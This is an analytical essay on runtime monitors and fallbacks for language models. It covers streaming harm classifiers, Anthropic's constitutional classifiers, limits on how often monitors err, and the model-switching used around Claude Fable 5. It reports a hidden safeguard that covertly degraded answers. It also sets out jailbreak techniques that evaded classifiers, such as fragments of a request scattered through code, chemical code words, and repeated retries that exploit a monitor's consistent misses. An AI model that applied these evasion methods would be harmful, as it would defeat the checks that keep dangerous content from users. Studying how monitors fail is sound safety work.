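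On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer to flag it, which is roughly the first 75 words, since harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words. This figure shows where in the answer the alarm came, but not how long after the harm began. An alarm at word 75 is 70 words late if the harm began at word 5, but early if the harm began at word 200.

The monitor did worse on unfamiliar data. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections into one figure out of 100, was 97 for harmful answers on FineHarm but averaged 74.5 when Fang and colleagues tested it on three other collections of answers. Schirmer and colleagues similarly found that a smaller version of the monitor caught almost every harmful answer in FineHarm, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations in a collection of human attacks.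 They conclude that the quality of the signal a monitor receives limits how well it can perform.

Kavumba and colleagues came closer to testing lag with their monitor, StreamGuard. They used 813 harmful answers, each labelled with the sentence where the harm appears, and counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the answers and late for 2.5%, and it missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor trained to spot when a text becomes harmful, was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. However, the harm was in the first sentence in 91% of the answers, so the test shows little about harm that follows a long harmless opening.

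SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences, averaged over five datasets. It also wrongly stopped 7.41% of harmless answers, with rates from 4.5% to 15.2% depending on the dataset. SentGuard counted from the start of the answer, as Li and colleagues did, so a very early alarm improves the result even if the harm begins much later.

Fang and colleagues looked for such early alarms in 300 harmful answers in which the harmful part was easy to locate. They had people mark the first harmful token in each answer. The alarms from their own monitor, NExT-Guard, had much the same distribution of positions as the human marks, while those from Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to come earlier. The researchers attribute the earlier alarms to overfitting, saying that these monitors react to isolated keywords instead of the meaning of the text.

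### Too early, or early on purpose?

Kavumba and colleagues want a monitor to raise the alarm before harmful text appears. The lag is then negative, so the service needs no buffer. The fallback also starts from clean text, which matters because models tend to continue existing harmful text.

The method lets designers choose the size of this safety margin by labelling each beginning with the worst or mildest score among its 16 continuations instead of the average. The false alarms in the table come from harmless answers that share many words with dangerous requests.

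| Label for each beginning | Alarm on time | Harm missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst continuation | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Mildest continuation | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The defence of early alarms works only if the monitor responds to signs of what the text will become. A monitor that stops at the word "kill" will catch some violent answers early, but it will also stop an explanation of how to kill a frozen computer program. Testing on the 300 answers can't show which kind of monitor is in use, because all of them became harmful and so every early alarm turned out to be justified.

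Harmless answers that contain alarming words are a better test of whether a monitor just reacts to keywords. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has been accused of this, wrongly flagged 4.6% of them, about the same as the 4.5% flagged by StreamGuard, which was designed to forecast harm. Fang and colleagues show individual texts that Qwen3Guard-Stream flags for no good reason, but they don't count how often this happens.

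Training on FineHarm's labels could well teach a monitor to look for keywords, since they mark every noun and verb in a harmful sentence. But Li and colleagues also trained their monitor on the label of the whole answer so that it would anticipate what comes next. One of their example answers explains why poaching is illegal, then offers a guide for people "determined to pursue this criminal activity". The monitor responded to the "However" between the two parts, which signals a change in direction but isn't a harmful word. Some of the early alarms are therefore intended, but nobody has measured how many come from keywords.

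NExT-Guard matched the human marks more closely, but it may not be the better monitor overall. Its average F1 score for answers was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best rival that works during generation, but its lead came from one of the three datasets, where it scored 88.8 and that rival scored 63.7. On the other two, it was level or slightly behind.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tested its monitors on traffic from a real chat service, where most users are not attackers. Training starts from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. Language models then write thousands of examples of both. The first system had one classifier for prompts and another that checked the answer at every token.

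Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that made it answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

An improved version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000.

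Attackers then found two weaknesses. They scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. They also told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which look innocent to a monitor that reads only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a monitor that reads the prompt and answer together, which made attacks harder but increased the compute needed for monitoring by 50%.

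To reduce computation, they split the monitor into two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway as it writes. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it too, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's alarm brings in a better monitor rather than switching to the fallback, so a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal. The two stages also complement each other, because their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

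| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

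The refusal rate for the final design comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. In November 2026, *Exstill* (2026) still cited these figures for Anthropic, and reported that Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to catch people preparing cyberattacks.

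The savings are impressive, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it for comparison, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new design. The two intermediate designs refused even less.

Nobody in the test programme found a method that defeated the final design on all eight target questions. Experts outside the programme did find such methods against the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The ranking of the designs by robustness is uncertain because some had only one or two known serious weaknesses. All of these designs cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures don't show how well a monitor would recognise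 other kinds of harm.

Neither paper reports the detection lag. When Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 recorded attacks, they counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any point in the answer. They note that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed. If the monitor raised the alarm only at the last sentence and the system did not buffer its output, the reader would already have seen the rest.

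### Most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of the harmful conversations and falsely flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and falsely flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

The monitor in this example is very accurate, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a tiny false alarm rate makes most of the alarms false. Only the false alarm rate changes across the table.

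| False alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 7.41% | 74,093 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The first rate is SentGuard's average. The last is close to what the best monitors achieve in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which reports false alarm rates of 0.01% to 0.04% for its own monitor on answers. The SentGuard and SingProbe rates aren't directly comparable, because SingProbe was tested on school maths, programming tasks and general questions, which rarely sound dangerous, while some of SentGuard's harmless examples were chosen to resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from real traffic, but it counts every refusal, and some of those may have been correct.

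A second stage helps because it checks a smaller group of conversations in which harm is more common. If a probe sends the classifier 5.5% of a million conversations, including all 100 harmful ones, 1 in 550 of the conversations the classifier checks is harmful, instead of 1 in 10,000.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service closes the user's account, it punishes about ten innocent people for every guilty one. If it deletes a sentence and tries again, most of the 1,000 people wrongly flagged may not notice. Staff who review the alarms by hand would see about ten false ones for each real one and might stop taking them seriously, as the F-16's engineers feared pilots would. For a danger as serious as a nerve agent, a service might reasonably refuse 1,000 harmless conversations in a million to stop 95 harmful ones. Five harmful conversations would still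 get through, and the 95% detection rate holds only while attackers write the kind of prompts the researchers used to test the monitor.

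## What can still be guaranteed when the monitor makes errors?

Ending an answer enforces a prefix-closed requirement perfectly only if the monitor never makes a mistake. Even the best monitors for harmful text miss some of it, so engineers can at most prove a limit on the probability of harm. The monitor's error rate on single proposals isn't enough to prove that limit, because a language model can propose again after a rejection.

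### More tries, more errors

Suppose a monitor wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, and a generator makes one bad proposal after another until the monitor lets one through. If the errors are independent, the monitor admits at least one of *k* bad proposals with probability

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

This is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The example comes from *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, by Guangxi Wan and colleagues. They point out that the generator does not have to be malicious. Any system that samples several answers and uses one that passes runs the same risk.

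When the generator can retry after a rejection, the probability that a bad proposal gets through depends on how the monitor's errors are related. Suppose the monitor accepts 5% of bad proposals. If it either accepts or rejects all the bad proposals in a series of tries, retrying adds no risk and the probability stays at 5%. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, and the probability is 5% times the number of tries, which reaches 100% at 20 tries. A service that allows ten tries can therefore keep the total at or below 5% by using a threshold that admits only 0.5% of bad proposals, though this causes more false alarms. The limit holds only if the generator receives no information about a rejection except that it happened. If it also receives the monitor's score, it can search for proposals that the monitor misjudges.

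Usually some of the proposals are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses systems that draw several candidates and pick at random among those that pass a check. The table shows a hard case in which only one proposal in 20 is safe, and the monitor admits every safe proposal and 5% of the harmful ones.

| Proposals drawn | Safe answer released | Harmful answer released | Nothing passes, so the fallback acts |
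|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 20 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 1% |

When the system draws more proposals, it uses the fallback less often and instead gives answers that are almost as likely to be harmful as safe. The share of safe answers can't rise much above 51%, however many proposals the system draws, because safe proposals barely outnumber harmful ones among those that pass the monitor. Having the monitor check the same proposal again helps little, because its repeated verdicts on one text are not independent.

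### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor certify a whole set of actions without looking at the generator's proposal. If the proposal is in the set, the system carries it out. Otherwise the fallback acts. The error that matters is now an unsafe action in the set, and the generator can't make this more likely by trying 50 times, because the set stays the same.

They prove that this is the right error to control. The worst possible generator has access to the true state of the world and the certified set, so it proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. If the set contains none, no unsafe proposal can get through. The probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. For any other generator, the risk is no higher.

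A health service could apply the idea to 200 replies that doctors have reviewed. The service doesn't know everything about the patient, so it lists what could be true of them and allows only the replies that would be safe in every case. If the records might be missing a penicillin allergy, the service excludes the reply recommending amoxicillin. The model can then choose any of the remaining replies.

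The service needs all the relevant facts to be correct. If it relies on 13 facts, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, all 13 will be correct only 51% of the time.

### The limit for a whole run

Let *r*ₜ be an upper limit on the probability that the set certified at step *t* contains an unsafe action, whatever has happened before. Let η be the residual risk of the *design-time certificate*, the engineers' case that the system stays safe if it carries out only safe proposals and otherwise uses the fallback. For a run of *T* steps, Wan and colleagues prove that

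P(violation) ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T + η.

A violation requires an unsafe action in at least one of the sets or a failure of the certificate, so the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities of these individual errors. This limit holds even if the errors are not independent or somebody replaces the generator halfway through the run.

The sum grows with the number of steps. With 1,000 steps at a risk of 0.0001 each and a perfect certificate, the limit is 0.1. With 10,000 steps, it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Checking whole sentences instead of tokens reduces the number of terms in the sum, but the service has to hold back more text.

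It is also hard to show that a risk is small. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which studies checks on AI agents that modify themselves, calculates that showing a false-admission rate of at most 5% takes about 59 separate bad cases with no errors, and showing a rate of at most 0.01% takes about 30,000. The language model judge in that paper had a measured false-admission rate of 10%.

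The limit doesn't have to grow with every step if the uncertainty is about something that doesn't change. Suppose one patient record in 1,000 is wrong, and software uses a fixed, error-free rule to determine from the record which replies are allowed. The probability of harm is then at most 0.001 + η for the whole conversation, even one of 1,000 messages. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining all statistical error to the estimate of the state. In classic Simplex, the monitor knows the state exactly and applies a fixed rule, so only η remains.

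### Do text systems meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes *no bypass*, meaning that the generator can affect the world only through the monitor. A chat service can arrange this, but a software error can create a bypass, as when one let up to 128 tokens through after Anthropic's classifier had flagged an answer. A monitor that trusts the generator's own claims also creates a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the generator reports high confidence. A language model acting as judge has a similar weakness, because the text it is judging can include arguments for its own approval.

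The fallback must also be safe after any text the monitor has let through. Ending the answer meets this condition for prefix-closed requirements, but not when an incomplete answer can be dangerous. If the fallback is another language model, η includes the probability that it writes harmful text, and nobody can calculate that probability for every possible prefix.

The hardest condition to meet is a small *r*ₜ after every possible history. In the paper's examples, errors come from measurement noise that the generator doesn't control. A text classifier usually gives the same result for the same text, so its errors are repeatable. If it misses one harmful text, a generator could produce that text every time, and the risk for that history would be 1. A 5% miss rate on a test set therefore can't go into the sum as *r*ₜ = 0.05 if the limit has to hold for any generator. It may be a fair estimate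 for one model with ordinary users, but a new model or a determined attacker can change the rate.

Ray similarly concludes that, for agents, calibrating a judge on ordinary data doesn't protect against an attacker who can rewrite what the judge sees, even if the rewriting is limited. Blocking an action can also change what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on recordings made without a monitor may not apply once the monitor is switched on.

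Exact checks, such as a banned-phrase filter, a grammar or a list of reviewed replies, give a certified set with no statistical error, but only for requirements that a program can fully verify.

### Situations that look alike

Sometimes no monitor can do well, because the evidence doesn't show which situation it is in. Suppose people ask a service how to open a locked car without a key. It should help owners and refuse thieves. Wan and colleagues prove that any monitor in such a position satisfies

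α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the probability of helping a thief and β is the probability of refusing an owner. The number δ measures how different the two groups' conversations are, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

Suppose 20% of owners upload a registration document, thieves never do, and the conversations are otherwise identical. Then δ is 0.2. Whatever rule the monitor uses, its probability of helping can differ between the two groups by at most δ. So if the service wants to help no more than 1% of thieves, it can help at most 21% of owners and must refuse at least 79%.

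If thieves start uploading forged documents that look just like real ones, as often as owners upload real ones, δ falls to 0. The service must then refuse at least 99% of owners to keep the same protection. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same conversation. Asking another question helps only if owners and thieves tend to answer it differently.

The service can avoid the choice by accepting only customers whose identity it has already checked, or by giving an answer that is safe for both groups, such as the phone number of a breakdown service.

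A separate limit applies when the main model is often wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model's average error is μ and the target for released answers is α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. For a model that is wrong 24% of the time and a target of 10%, this is 15.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong, and even a perfect monitor has to withhold 156 of them to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. A smaller model in the same test, with an average error of 42%, would have to withhold at least 35.6%.

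### InferenceGuard: a budget for harm

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer a budget for harm, which starts at 10 in the experiments. As the answer grows, a learned cost model assigns costs of zero or more, and the system subtracts them from the budget. The state includes the remaining budget as well as the text. An answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

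They prove that if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Exceeding the budget incurs an infinite penalty, so even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so would make the expected penalty infinite.

InferenceGuard, the paper's system, only approximates this ideal. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, samples several continuations at a time and keeps those that score best. With a finite penalty, the system can accept a small risk of violation. If the penalty is 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the budget adds only 0.1 to the expected penalty. The search can also fail to sample a safe continuation when one exists.

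On test prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers within the budget. The other 9% exceeded the limit in the theorem. All answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, stayed within the budget. The same cost model guided the search and graded the answers, so a harmful answer that it assigned a low cost would count as safe.

The theorem makes no assumption about who writes the prompt, but an attacker can look for harmful text to which the cost model assigns a low cost. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

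### C-SafeGen: a limit from test prompts

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead uses tests to calculate an upper limit on average risk. Its system checks an answer after each claim, which usually ends at a full stop or a new line. If a guard model flags the text, the system deletes the latest claim and tries again. The researchers run the complete system on a set of prompts, average the guard's risk scores and use the result to calculate a limit on the true average. For example, if 300 prompts give an average risk of 2%, the limit is about 4.5% with 95% confidence.

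They state this in their theorem as a limit on the risk of a reply, but their proof limits the average risk across replies. An average of 4.5% could mean that 45 of every 1,000 replies are certain to cause harm. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves a limit that holds at every moment of a run, with an allowance for gradual change, but that limit is also on the average risk of released answers.

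Because the guard model also defines the risk, testing the complete system can miss harm that gets through on retries, even though the scores come from the final answers. If repeated tries eventually produce a harmful claim that the guard misses, the measured risk falls while the real harm remains.

Another of the paper's theorems is wrong as stated. According to the theorem, deleting and resampling claims gives the same mix of answers as generating whole answers and discarding the unsafe ones. Suppose a model starts with A or B equally often, both openings pass the monitor, and 90% of continuations are safe after A but only 10% after B. Then 90% of the remaining answers start with A if unsafe answers are discarded whole, but only 50% do if just the latest claim is resampled. The error affects which safe answers users get, but not the calculated risk limit.

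In tests with a 10% target, every setting the method certified stayed below it. The prompts came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, with added character strings optimised to break the language model's safety training. The limit therefore covers one kind of attack, prepared in advance and aimed at the language model rather than the guard. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks or a change in users' questions may undermine the limit.

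Such a change can matter a lot even without an attacker. Kotte used one dataset to set thresholds for releasing answers, then applied them to another. The released answers exceeded the risk target in 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's average error was above that target.

### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety of an agent into three contracts. Each contract states the conditions a layer of checks relies on and how likely the layer is to meet its guarantee when those conditions hold. The paper's example is a care-home robot that takes instructions through a language model. One layer rejects plans that break the rules, such as a plan to enter rooms during rest hours. Another checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is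 under way. The last controls movement, for instance by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, their failure rates add up to 0.23, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.77, however the failures are related. The paper also gives an exact formula, which multiplies the probabilities that each layer works given that the earlier ones have worked. With illustrative figures, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86.

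A third formula in the paper is supposed to give a lower limit, but it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 the paper calculates exactly from the same figures. The formula adds back the probability that two layers fail together but doesn't subtract the 0.004 probability that all three fail at once.

Bensalem and colleagues chose these numbers with published results for similar components in mind, not from tests of a particular judge or dataset. They describe the formulas as a target for certification, not as ready-to-use certificates. They give the layer that checks the surroundings a reliability of 0.90 on the assumption that nobody is attacking the system. They cite tests in which leading language models without a dedicated monitor missed 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72% when an attacker had disguised the requests. If that layer's reliability fell to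 0.75, the lower limit for the whole system would drop from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising both other layers to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.73.

The contracts also lack the main advantage of Simplex. When a company updates the language model, the structure of the contracts stays the same, but engineers have to measure all the probabilities again.

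## What have chat services that switch models shown?

Companies already use monitors for harmful text to decide when to switch models, although nobody can prove that such a monitor almost never errs. Anthropic has documented its system in the most detail. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a language model so good at biology and at finding software flaws that Anthropic would not offer it to the public without new safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic said that classifiers would detect requests on dangerous subjects and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Vetted partners could use the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

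In Simplex terms, Fable is the primary controller, the classifiers are the monitor and Opus is the fallback. Anthropic has kept this design through two updates. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and adjusted its safety interventions at the same time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

### What happens to a flagged request

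Suppose a pharmacologist asks Fable to help turn a toxin from snake venom into a drug for high blood pressure. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, the request goes through these steps:

1. The classifiers check everything that Fable reads. This includes files, web search results and Claude's memory, so text that the user never typed can set off the alarm.
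2. If they flag the request, the service runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. Later messages in the conversation also go to Opus, until the user selects Fable again.

This is latched switching, in which the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. A user who goes back to Fable may trigger the same alarm again, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they rewrite the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

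The fallback model depends on the subject, and Anthropic has changed some of the pairings since the launch.

| Subject of the request | At launch, 9 June 2026 | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8, for most questions | Opus 5, mainly for research that could also serve a weapons programme |
| Distillation (using Fable's answers to train a competing model) | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
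| Building frontier language models | No switch; a hidden safeguard weakened Fable's answers | An Opus model |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same pairings, with flagged biology requests going to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is newer and more capable than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic considers it weak enough to take over in biology. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own classifiers that pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains, so Fable's flagged requests go directly to Opus 4.8.

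Opus's own safeguards can also block the request. The pharmacologist then gets no answer and has to reword the question or apply to one of Anthropic's verification programmes, which give approved security and life science teams looser safeguards.

Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request returns a refusal and a reason, according to Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the *System Card* (2026). *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that developers must request the fallback in every call and can easily omit it from features such as retry buttons. The service also returns a refusal when Opus is overloaded, which can meet Sha's requirement of timeliness when the busy model can't.

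### Blocks in the middle of an answer

The classifiers can also stop Fable after it has started writing. On the API, Anthropic's fallback feature then keeps the text the reader has already received, marks where the switch happened, and has Opus continue from there. Bricken and colleagues promise that "nothing streamed is ever discarded". Developers who handle the fallback in their own software can do the same. Anthropic doesn't normally let them write the beginning of an answer for Opus 4.8 to continue, but it makes an exception for answers that Fable left unfinished.

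This is convenient when a false alarm stops a harmless answer halfway. But if the alarm was correct, Opus is given the start of a harmful answer as though it had written it, and models tend to continue such text. Opus's classifiers still check the continuation, so the risk may be small, but restarting from the user's request would avoid it.

A reader of the finished text may not notice a switch that happens before the first word. The stream then begins with Opus's answer, and no event announces the change. Later turns that go directly to Opus carry no marker either. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and Bricken and colleagues tell developers to rely on the usage record, which lists each model that worked on the request.

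### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic hid one of Fable's safeguards from users. It applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would "not fall back to a different model". Instead, Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. A researcher could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for Fable's best work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

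According to Anthropic's original wording, the hidden safeguard covered only frontier model development and involved no second model. Distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity and biology led to a visible switch from the start. Two press accounts differ from this wording and from each other. WinBuzzer (2026) describes a hidden safeguard that degraded answers to suspected distillation. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a researcher building an AI system, whose requests would go to a less capable model.

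It was closer to a correcting filter than to Simplex, because it altered the primary controller's output instead of replacing it. Fable's users couldn't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so they couldn't know when to check the work or try another model.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false alarms. The point about probing is sound, because an attacker who sees every alarm can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, but wouldn't know to do so if the alarm were hidden.

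Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. From that week, requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. That fits the company's original reasoning, since a safeguard that people can probe has to be set more cautiously.

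The change didn't satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of request altogether. A visible notice also doesn't address the earlier complaint from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, that Anthropic was free to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

Anthropic has since made probing more expensive. At launch, it did not charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before Fable wrote anything. By September, it was charging for such requests when the subject was biology, distillation or frontier model development, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It chose the subjects where it says false alarms are rarest, but people whose requests are flagged by mistake in those subjects are now charged too.

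### How often Fable hands over

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch. This figure is an upper limit on an average from early data, and it includes switches caused by both correct and false alarms.

Switching is still frequent. In Anthropic's trial the previous winter, classifiers that blocked requests outright stopped only 0.05% of traffic. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. But Anthropic could tolerate far more alarms with Fable partly because the user still gets an answer from Opus, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

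Because harmless users vastly outnumber malicious ones, most of those alarms must come from people who meant no harm. Anthropic doesn't count all of these as errors, because it intends to withhold Fable's full abilities from any request that could help an attack, whoever makes it.

The burden also falls very unevenly, since a virologist may trigger a switch with almost every question and someone planning holidays may never see one. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), a collection of independent evaluators' experiences. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

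### Whose score is it?

Switching made it unclear which model evaluators were testing. They could let Opus answer the flagged questions and report a score for the two models together, or count every refusal as a failure. In Vals AI's tests, the choice hardly affected Fable's overall score, which was 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

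That drop is also evidence of false alarms. Opus must have correctly answered about 38% of the whole test in Fable's place, so the classifiers flagged at least that share of the questions. These are exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which few people would consider a step towards a weapon.

The research firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. It included Opus's answers in the scoring, and Fable still ranked first.

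On long tasks, Fable could start the work and Opus could finish it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, with the system switching to Opus partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus did some or all of the work, and 22.0% overall. For the overall rate to be that high, Opus must have worked on only about 15% of the scored tasks, so the 35% was probably counted on a different basis. The lower pass rate with Opus doesn't show that handovers damage the work, since those tasks may have been harder to begin with.

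Anthropic's coding tool recorded these switches in a log rather than in the answers, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The UK's AI Security Institute has since added automatic counts of switches to Inspect, its testing software. *Fallbacks*, the documentation for this feature, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. To tell the two apart, evaluators can have Inspect report an error after any refusal.

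Both scoring methods are valid. A score without Opus comes closer to measuring Fable itself, while a combined score measures what customers receive. The combined score can change when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers, even if Fable stays the same. On tests of dangerous skills, the design is meant to produce a low combined score. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

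The company's comparison table reports Fable 5.2's results with the safeguards on, unless marked otherwise. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards therefore seem to lower the score on that test only slightly, though it may contain few of the subjects that trigger them.

### Moving the boundary

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Fable's is much larger than any earlier model's. The idea is that an attacker who gets past the classifiers with a small trick will reach only the harmless requests inside the margin.

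Control engineers can calculate the margin they need from figures such as a vehicle's maximum acceleration. No such figure exists for how much a clever rewording can help a request get past a classifier, so Anthropic has to judge the size of its margin from attacks people have tried.

In those tests before the launch, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them.

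Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

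The episode shows a weakness in the fallback as well as in the monitor. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the report and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued from this that Fable had revealed nothing uniquely dangerous. But the new classifier sends these requests to Opus 4.8, which by the same evidence can complete them. For such requests, the switch annoys programmers and does little to hinder an attacker, unless Opus's own safeguards block them.

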